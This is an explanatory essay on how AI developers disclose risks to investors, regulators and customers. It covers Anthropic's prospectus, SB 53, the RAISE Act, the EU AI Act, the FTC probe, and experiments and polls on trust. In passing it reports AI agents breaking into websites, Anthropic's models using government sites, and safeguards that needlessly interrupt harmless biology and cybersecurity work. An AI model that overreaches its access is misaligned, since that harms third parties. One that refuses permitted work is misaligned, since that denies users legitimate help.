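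A risk factor also creates no duty to reduce the risk. If Anthropic releases a model faster than it can develop safeguards and its share price collapses after an accident, it can point out that it warned buyers this might happen. The warning shifts part of the loss to investors who bought the shares anyway. People who never bought shares get nothing from the warning and can't sue under Section 11.

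Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how the company's products could harm everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and the traumatic work of Kenyan content moderators. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would tell the public who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Many of the register's examples involve other companies' systems, so their absence from Anthropic's filing isn't surprising. His more general point still holds, because a prospectus isn't meant to protect bystanders.

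Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Delaware also requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures so far have described its efforts rather than their results.

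Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the same document was too mild. He wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his reading, the company won't slow down alone, though it will admit outside evaluators, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz and the journalists who called the prospectus extreme are mostly comparing it with different things, since it can be unusually alarming for a securities filing and still milder than Amodei's essays.

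Investors don't appear to have punished Anthropic for weakening its promises. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. SaferAI never raised the grade afterward, yet Anthropic's valuation later rose by more than $900 billion. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026, the month it removed its commitment to pause. Revenue was growing very fast in the same period, so the sequence doesn't show that investors approved of the change, but it suggests that any penalty was too small to notice.

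### Three disclosure regimes

Securities law covers safety only insofar as it affects the share price. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish or report information about the dangers themselves. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

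| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
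| **What the public gets** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises tests for catastrophic risk | A safety framework and reports on new models | A summary of the training data, and summaries of safety documents where they would help reduce risk |
| **What others get in private** | Officials get incident reports and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Officials get incident reports | Officials get full safety reports; businesses that build on a model get an account of its limits |
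| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Misleading statements** | A ban covering catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's own framework | Penalties for false statements | Fines for misleading answers to the European Commission |
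| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |

For a large company, a $1 million penalty is far smaller than a penalty of 3% of turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

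Companies also can't assume that either state law will survive in its present form, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government has since added its own demands. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the administration's Super Intelligence Force had told the whole industry in October to give notice of incidents immediately and fix them. The force was responding to Anthropic's models using government websites.

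California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Mowshowitz had objected that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, which left the public to rely on trust. The law still lets a developer change its framework, and even weaken it, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

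These laws don't require a company to disclose most everyday failures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Invented court cases and wrong refunds fall far below that threshold. Even many break-ins by AI agents would fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident if nobody was physically hurt. A developer may also remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed, explain why and keep the original for five years.

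The EU comes closest to helping ordinary buyers. A startup that builds its agent on someone else's model is entitled to documents explaining the model's capabilities and limitations, but the startup's customers, such as the shop owner, have no matching right to learn how often the finished agent gives a wrong answer.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Officials often can't know that a report is misleading unless an employee tells them. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks by forbidding a developer to punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

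SB 53's protection depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't list private evaluators or journalists. For example, Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI is over his messages to METR, a private non-profit. SB 53 doesn't list METR as a protected recipient, even for messages about a serious danger. Other laws might protect such a message, but an employee would need legal advice before sending it.

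The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which protects them when they report illegal conduct or substantial dangers to public health or safety. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

American securities law gives some AI employees another way to report concerns. The SEC forbids companies to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it, even through a confidentiality agreement. In large cases, it pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Once a company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders. Suppose a tester at the hypothetical startup finds that the published error rate is false. The tester has strong federal protection for reporting it if the number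 is in the prospectus, but may have much less if it is only on the website, even though shop owners are more likely than investors to act on the number.

### When one audience reads what another was told

When a company writes differently for each audience, its statements to one can become evidence against its statements to another. American courts let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, whether from an advertisement, an essay or a securities filing. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line that Chakravorti singles out.

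Suppose the startup tells investors that its agent still gets 11% of refund questions wrong, while its website promises "answers your customers can trust". A shop that lost money could use the investor document to prove that the startup knew about the errors. If the startup instead told shareholders that serious errors were rare but gave customers' lawyers a long list of them, an investor could use that list as evidence that it knew otherwise. The startup could avoid both problems by publishing the same figure everywhere, or by removing it everywhere, which is cheaper and needs no new test when the product changes.

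Anthropic emphasized different things to customers and investors within two months. In September it told customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was warning its customers that safeguards might stop legitimate work. In October Anthropic told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking biological weapons.

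Both of Anthropic's statements can be true. Suppose the old safeguards stopped 1,000 biology sessions, of which 990 were harmless and ten were malicious. If the new safeguards stop 150 sessions, including all ten malicious ones, they interrupt fewer harmless users without reducing safety. If they stop 150 but catch only four of the malicious ones, customers are still interrupted less often, but six malicious sessions get through. The 85% figure is the same in both cases. After an attack, a plaintiff would cite the September announcement and the October warning to argue that Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards knowing the danger, and Anthropic would need its test results to answer.

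The law of evidence removes part of the deterrent to candour. Under federal rules, if a company adds a warning after an injury, a plaintiff generally can't use it to prove that the company had been negligent. The rule doesn't protect warnings given before the injury, which could have prevented it.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC can now make such comparisons itself. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With both sets of documents, its lawyers can check what a company promised against what its staff knew at the time. To show that a claim was deceptive, the FTC must prove that it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them,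 but it doesn't have to prove intent.

A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case also depends on the difference between what the company knew and what it told the public.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company's prospectus appeared. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the agency named only Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

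The timing drew attention to another of Anthropic's risk factors, in which the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, and Anthropic had recently disclosed incidents that any consumer agency might want to examine. A demand for documents or testimony is not a finding of wrongdoing.

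Other companies will notice what the FTC does with the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. If the agency treats a voluntary report mainly as a list of things to punish, a competitor with similar incidents has a reason to disclose less, whereas going after a company that hid its incidents would give competitors a reason to disclose more. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Most of its past AI cases concerned exaggerated or untested sales claims, so they offer little guidance on how it will treat a company that reported its own failures.

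### Whether penalties make companies say less

Some securities rules are meant to keep companies quiet for a time. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, it gave no price or number of shares and cited Rule 135, which permits only a bare notice so that companies can't stir up demand before investors can read the warnings. The rule didn't prevent Amodei from publishing his essay on AI's dangers in September.

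Penalties for misstatement can also discourage useful statements. Suppose a startup expects an extra $50,000 in profit if it publishes its exact error rates. Its lawyer estimates a 5% chance that a court will later call the figures misleading, at a cost of $2 million. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the startup withholds the figures even though it believes they are accurate. If the law excused honest mistakes and the chance fell to 1%, the expected penalty would be $20,000 and the startup would publish.

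SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies similar protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except in initial public offerings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology firms issued more forecasts after the change, and that the increase was larger among firms that faced a greater risk of lawsuits.

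In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk examined 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 and found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued. But Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that companies often announced poor earnings early, probably in part to avoid lawsuits, since investors who learn of a loss late are more likely to sue.

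These studies concern earnings and forecasts, which listed companies must eventually report. A profit shortfall will appear in the next quarterly accounts, so a manager gains little by hiding it, but an 11% error rate on refunds may never be reported. Penalties for false statements are therefore more likely to make companies stay silent about everyday AI failures than about earnings, unless a law or a large customer also requires them to publish the number.

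## Experiments on admitting limitations to users

If the hypothetical startup publishes its breakdown and admits that its agent gets 11% of refund questions wrong, shop owners might say in a survey that they trust the agent less. They might also send refund questions to a person, so the same agent would cause far fewer mistakes. Sales could rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers who study such admissions therefore have to measure separately how much people say they trust a system, how well their trust matches its reliability, and whether they use or buy it.

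Many studies measure only one of these. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that use or acceptance alone doesn't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Companies can count their sales and ask customers about trust, but they seldom see whether customers caught the AI's errors.

### A simulated market with good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues paid 330 people online to make 30 decisions each. Participants judged whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small sum for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%, much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The systems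 changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

In each of these markets, half of the participants saw only the systems' names, and the other half also saw an accuracy score, a condition the researchers call partial disclosure. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a weak product can do well on a benchmark that doesn't resemble its customers' work. Another 30 people, all in the market with nine bad systems, also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

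The table's second and third columns follow from the experiment's design. The last two are calculated from the results, and the delegation figures combine people who saw scores with people who didn't.

| Bad systems out of ten | Correct answers from a system picked at random | Correct answers from a random system with a high score | Decisions people delegated | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
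|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% right on their own. At that accuracy, people in the market with six bad systems should have answered alone if they couldn't see the scores and delegated everything if they could. But the scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated in any market. They did help people choose better systems when delegating, and in the market with six bad systems this was enough to make up for having twice as many bad systems as the best market.

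Full disclosure raised delegation and produced about three more correct answers per ten decisions than no disclosure in the same market. Even so, people delegated only 57.7% of decisions to systems that they knew were right 90% of the time. By answering the rest themselves, they lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that this was due to overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI, but they didn't test these explanations. Irlenbusch describes experiments in which people also relied too little on human agents who demonstrably outperformed them, so some of this reluctance may have nothing to do with AI.

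The 57.7% figure comes from only 30 people, all in a market full of bad systems, and buyers in a better market might delegate more. The experiment also fixed the price and guaranteed that every label was true. It therefore tests a rule that binds all sellers, and it can't show what happens when one vendor admits a flaw and its rivals don't.

Experience did little to make up for a lack of disclosure. Participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the 30 rounds. A shop owner who seldom finds out whether an answer was right would probably do worse.

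### Showing people how a system can fail

Users need to know when to doubt an AI system, which a score for its overall accuracy doesn't show. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested an explanation meant to help with this on 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most.

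Participants first read one of five introductions. One contained no examples. Three each contained two example predictions, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth had one of each and also revealed a limitation, that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the system's real performance. Only the introduction that included the limitation reliably affected how closely these case-by-case ratings matched the system's performance. It did not reliably affect answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system, which suggests that a survey of overall trust could miss the effect of admitting a limitation.

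The results were less consistent than "reliably" suggests. In three of the six analyses of trust and four of the six analyses of estimated accuracy, people who read about the limitation differed from those who saw no examples. Trust was no better or worse calibrated among people who read about the limitation than among people who saw examples without it. Some of the effect may therefore have come from getting more information of any kind.

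Admitting the limitation didn't lower people's trust in the predictions, as a sales team might fear it would. Those who read about the limitation gave the predictions an average trust rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. But participants never had to act on the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the admission would have led them to use the system more.

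The cases people happened to see mattered far more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well participants calibrated their trust from case to case. The introduction explained about another 3%. So a shop owner may learn more from a trial on the shop's own questions than from the vendor's documentation. A short trial may not be enough, though, because calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases.

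### General warnings that AI makes mistakes

Most chatbots carry a much vaguer admission, a line saying that the AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments on such warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, judging by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI system recommended an answer for each of the first 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mixture of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

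The first experiment used 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of mistakes people made on the type of picture the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two groups of almost equal size.

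| Experiment | What participants read | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

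In the first experiment, the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wasn't statistically significant. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors, but this result doesn't establish that a company should state its error rate instead of its accuracy. The only clear difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted stage. The warning had no visible downside, since all three groups did equally well on the pictures that the AI got right.

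The same general warning that worked in the second experiment did almost nothing in the third while the AI was on. People who had read it made mistakes on 32% of the misleading pictures, compared with 4% for people who worked without AI. The warning may have helped after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read it then did about as well as those who had never used the AI, while people who hadn't read it still did significantly worse. But the direct comparison between those with and without the warning was again not significant.

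Ignorance of the error rate doesn't explain these mistakes. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's bad advice most often. Yet at the end they put its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups did. A warning that named the troublesome mixture of colours might have helped more, as "11% of refund answers are wrong" should help a shop more than "AI can make mistakes", but Vicente and Matute didn't test one.

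### Removing doubtful content

A company can also act on its doubts about an answer before the user sees it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work, to imagine they were journalists using AI-written biographies. On average, 43% of the facts were wrong. One group read the original text. For the others, Do and Geyer highlighted the doubtful parts in orange, highlighted the reliable parts in blue, replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", or made them vaguer, for example by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether statements about the person were correct, and they could check a Wikipedia page.

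| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Intention to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 2.26 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 2.46 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 2.48 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 2.83 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 2.90 |

Removing or blurring the doubtful parts led to higher trust than any of the three other versions. It also led to better judgments than highlighting those parts, but not significantly better than leaving the text unchanged. Intention to use the system did not differ significantly between the groups. Highlighting, the most open approach, had no measurable benefit on any of these outcomes.

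This doesn't mean companies should conceal how often their products fail. Do and Geyer removed the errors, so the edited biographies were more accurate and deserved more trust. The experiment relied on human checkers who had marked each fact as right or wrong. A commercial system has to estimate which parts are doubtful, so it will delete some true statements and keep some false ones. Users may not notice what is missing. Participants didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, perhaps because they had never heard of the people described.

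Stating doubt in the answer itself can work better than colouring the text. Do and Geyer cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and improved their judgments.

### Making the system sound impressive

An honest vendor would be at a serious disadvantage if a few sentences of praise could greatly increase trust, but the evidence on whether they can is mixed. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read a text about the history of AI, its technical abilities, or how to make tiramisu, then rate imaginary AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Compared with the recipe, the texts about AI made no significant difference to trust or to willingness to follow the system's advice. People trusted the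 insurance systems most and the relationship systems least, whatever they had read.

None of these texts admitted a limitation or described the particular system that participants were rating. An experiment at the University at Buffalo used descriptions closer to ordinary sales material. Manne (2025) reports in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* that more than 300 working adults read about a workplace AI tool, which the researchers described either as highly competent or in neutral terms. They then learned that it had made no errors, small errors or a major one. The praise raised trust and made people more forgiving of small errors, but after a major error trust collapsed regardless of the description.

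A vendor whose product makes only small errors could therefore benefit from boasting. Victoria Gonzalez, one of the Buffalo researchers, recommended teaching employees why AI sometimes makes mistakes, so that trust doesn't collapse after an error. This is plausible, but the experiment as reported had no group that was taught this beforehand.

### When advertisements admit a flaw

Marketing researchers have for much longer studied two-sided messages, which are advertisements or statements that admit a drawback along with the benefits. In a 2006 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Martin Eisend found that two-sided advertisements generally make the advertiser more credible. Across the research as a whole, this gain in credibility is more consistent than any increase in people's intention to buy. Some studies have found that intention falls, which is understandable because the message gives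 people a reason not to buy.

One explanation for the benefit is that people who have read an acknowledgement of something negative are less likely to think of counterarguments. *No product is perfect* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014) found this effect, which was stronger among people who prefer simple, well-organised information.

Admitting a flaw can make people like a product more. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) demonstrated this "blemishing effect" in four studies, in the laboratory and the field. People who received a small dose of negative information after a positive description viewed the product more favourably than people who received only the positive description. The effect depended on this order and appeared only when people processed the information with little effort. Stanford's business school, where Shiv teaches, quotes him as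 saying that the negative information must be "minor".

The hypothetical startup could meet these conditions by listing its agent's strengths and then mentioning that the dashboard comes in only one colour. Mentioning the 11% error rate on refunds would not meet them, because a shop could lose money over it. Business buyers also tend to examine a product carefully, and the blemishing effect did not appear among careful readers. Other advertising experiments suggest that people who care a lot about a purchase react more strongly to the negative content of a two-sided message.

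Eisend's analysis suggests that the effect depends on the size of the flaw and also on whether the advertiser seems to have volunteered the admission. Readers who know that a law or a journalist forced the admission have less reason to see it as a sign of honesty. If every vendor had to publish an error rate, buyers would be better informed, but no vendor would earn much credit for candour.

A dishonest company could also use these findings by admitting a trivial fault and saying nothing about a serious one. It may gain undeserved credibility, and customers' trust would become less well calibrated, since they would trust the product more while it stayed the same. Advertising studies seldom detect this because they usually measure credibility, attitudes and intention to buy, not whether people relied on the product appropriately.

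### Revealing bad news first

"Stealing thunder" is researchers' term for revealing damaging information before an opponent or a journalist can. The idea comes partly from courtrooms. In mock trials that Kipling Williams and colleagues reported in 1993, jurors were less likely to convict a defendant whose own lawyer first mentioned his earlier convictions than one whose record the prosecutor revealed. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to companies in 2005. People who read that a company had disclosed its own crisis found the company more credible and the crisis less severe than people who read that somebody else had broken the news.

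In both comparisons the bad news comes out anyway. A company deciding whether to admit a flaw has a third possibility, that nobody ever finds out. Suppose an admission would cost it a share A of its customers, and exposure by someone else would cost a larger share E. If the chance of exposure is q, the admission pays when

A < qE

If admitting a problem would drive away 4% of customers and having it exposed would drive away 20%, the company gains by speaking first only if the chance of exposure is above one in five. When an AI agent breaks into another company's website, the chance is probably that high, because the victim may report it. The chance may be lower for a raised error rate on refund questions, because each shop sees only its own complaints. The benefit of stealing thunder is therefore a stronger reason to disclose incidents than to disclose ordinary error rates.

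The best time to admit a flaw also depends on the purpose. The blemishing effect requires buyers to learn about the product's strengths first, and stealing thunder only works if the company discloses the flaw before its critics do. A vendor could meet both conditions by stating the flaw at the end of its product page on launch day.

### Why disclosing the use of AI is a different question

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who didn't. This well-known result seems to contradict the case for candour. The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however it was worded.

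The people in these experiments disclosed how they had done their work, whereas an AI vendor that publishes an error rate describes how well its product performs. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that others saw the use of AI as less proper. The startup's customers already know they are buying AI and don't consider it improper for an AI company to use it. A shop owner may also want to know the error rate to decide which questions a person should handle, a choice nobody faced in these experiments.

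Irlenbusch similarly distinguishes telling people that AI is involved from telling them how well it performs. In a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform, drivers' response rate fell by 11% when the company disclosed at the start of a call that the caller was a chatbot. The drivers learned nothing about how well the chatbot performed. In a forecasting experiment, people became less averse to an algorithm as they gained experience and received feedback on its results. Customers of the startup's shops may, like the drivers, be put off to learn that a machine is answering them.

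In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed their use of AI lost less trust than people exposed by a third party. This agrees with the research on stealing thunder, but again applies only when the facts would become known anyway.

### What nobody in these experiments had to buy

None of these experiments followed paying business customers from when they read the sales page to when they renewed their contract. Most of the participants were online volunteers, students or, in Do and Geyer's case, employees of a technology company. They usually spent less than an hour with a system they would never use again, and they had little money at stake. In a real business, an admission could also reassure the manager who buys the software but never reach the employees who use it.

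The experiments also leave out competition from rivals that stay silent about their flaws, which is what makes candour risky in the economic models. Erlei and colleagues labelled either every system or none, and participants in the other AI experiments never had to choose between a vendor that admitted a flaw and one that didn't. None of the experiments tested a warning of catastrophe, so they can't show whether talking about biological weapons makes a lab seem more trustworthy to someone who wants help with routine work such as invoicing.

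A vendor could fill much of this gap by randomly showing half of its prospective customers "96% accurate" and the other half the full breakdown. It would then record how many bought the agent, how many sent refund questions to a person, how many wrong answers reached the public, and how many renewed after a year. If 5% of visitors normally buy, the vendor would need about 6,700 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%.

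A startup with a few hundred prospects can't run such a test, but a large software company could run one in a few weeks, and some may have done so privately. A company would have little reason to publish the result if the breakdown reduced sales, and if it increased sales, publishing would let competitors use the discovery.

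## How customers have responded to companies' disclosures

Outside experiments, customers hear about an AI company's failures along with news about its products, its prices and the jobs AI might replace. Pollsters can measure how much people trust and use AI, but they can seldom trace a change in trust or use to something a company admitted.

### Low trust and rising use

Three American surveys in 2026 asked different questions about AI and trust. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23 how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup asked how much people trusted businesses to use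 AI responsibly (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, published July 2026).

| Survey | What people answered | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | "Not too much" confidence in companies, or none | 59% (August 2024) | 59% |
| Quinnipiac University | They can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% |
| Gallup | They trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | 31% (2025) | 27% |
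| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | They use ChatGPT | 34% (early 2025) | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University | They have used AI to research a topic | 37% (April 2025) | 51% |

Trust was low to begin with, and only Gallup found that it had fallen. But the share of Gallup's respondents who thought AI did more harm than good barely changed, at 39% compared with 40% in 2023. Use rose quickly over the same period. Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it, but that should have lowered the 2026 figure, because the new wording leaves out people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped.

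Many people use AI without trusting it much. In a February poll, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% were in both groups. Using AI with limited trust can be reasonable, since it is often right but sometimes produces made-up information. Almost half of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust AI's information "only some of the time".

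People who say they distrust AI don't always check its work. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% admitted relying on its output without checking its accuracy. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits when companies worry about such findings.

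The distrust extends beyond AI. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, and 17% in big business generally, compared with 67% in small business. The public would probably be sceptical of an AI company even if it never admitted a fault.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% of Americans thought businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. But that question was about whether businesses disclose that they use AI, not whether AI companies disclose how often their products fail. Respondents could also ask for more transparency without giving anything up, and Quinnipiac didn't ask whether they would choose a product because of it.

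Half of American adults still don't use chatbots. When Pew asked them why, the most common major reason was lack of interest, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy. Publishing an honest error rate could put off people who worry about accuracy, or reassure those who imagine a higher one. Pew's question can't show which effect would be larger.

### What business buyers tell pollsters

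Business customers matter more than the general public to some AI companies. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its money from businesses, and only 6% of adults in Pew's survey used its Claude model. Surveys of business customers are harder to trust because the firms that publish them often have a commercial interest in the results.

The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in autumn 2024. Organisations that had moved to a new language model most often gave security and safety as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). If these answers are accurate, security and safety matter about as much as price or performance when a business changes models.

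But Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, and the same survey showed Anthropic doubling its share of the business market. The gaps between the four reasons are also smaller than the margin of error. More importantly, "security and safety" combines two concerns. A bank that asks whether a supplier will leak its customers' records may have no interest in whether the model could help someone make a weapon. When Menlo asked buyers how they chose finished AI applications, the top answers were return on investment (30%) and fit with their industry (26%).

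Cisco, which sells security products, reported in 2024 that 94% of organisations believed their customers wouldn't buy from them if they failed to protect data properly. Cisco surveyed 2,600 security and privacy professionals, whose budgets depend on that belief. It didn't survey the customers, so the figure is not direct evidence that buyers demand safety.

The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet shows that some government buyers ask for performance results, though vendors often omit them. To learn whether safety evidence decides a purchase, researchers would need to know how often an agency rejected a vendor that omitted these results, or chose a rival because it provided them.

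### The argument that safety talk repels people

Airlines rarely mention safety in their advertisements, although passengers care about it more than almost anything else. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that AI companies should do the same. She cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements because these might remind people of a crash.

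Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security in response to threats of hijackings and bombings. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the disaster finally persuaded airlines to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino's example from AI is an Anthropic television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It opened with a burning house, then showed facial-recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones. A voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Its tone was very different from the empowerment and efficiency that Serazio found in other AI commercials.

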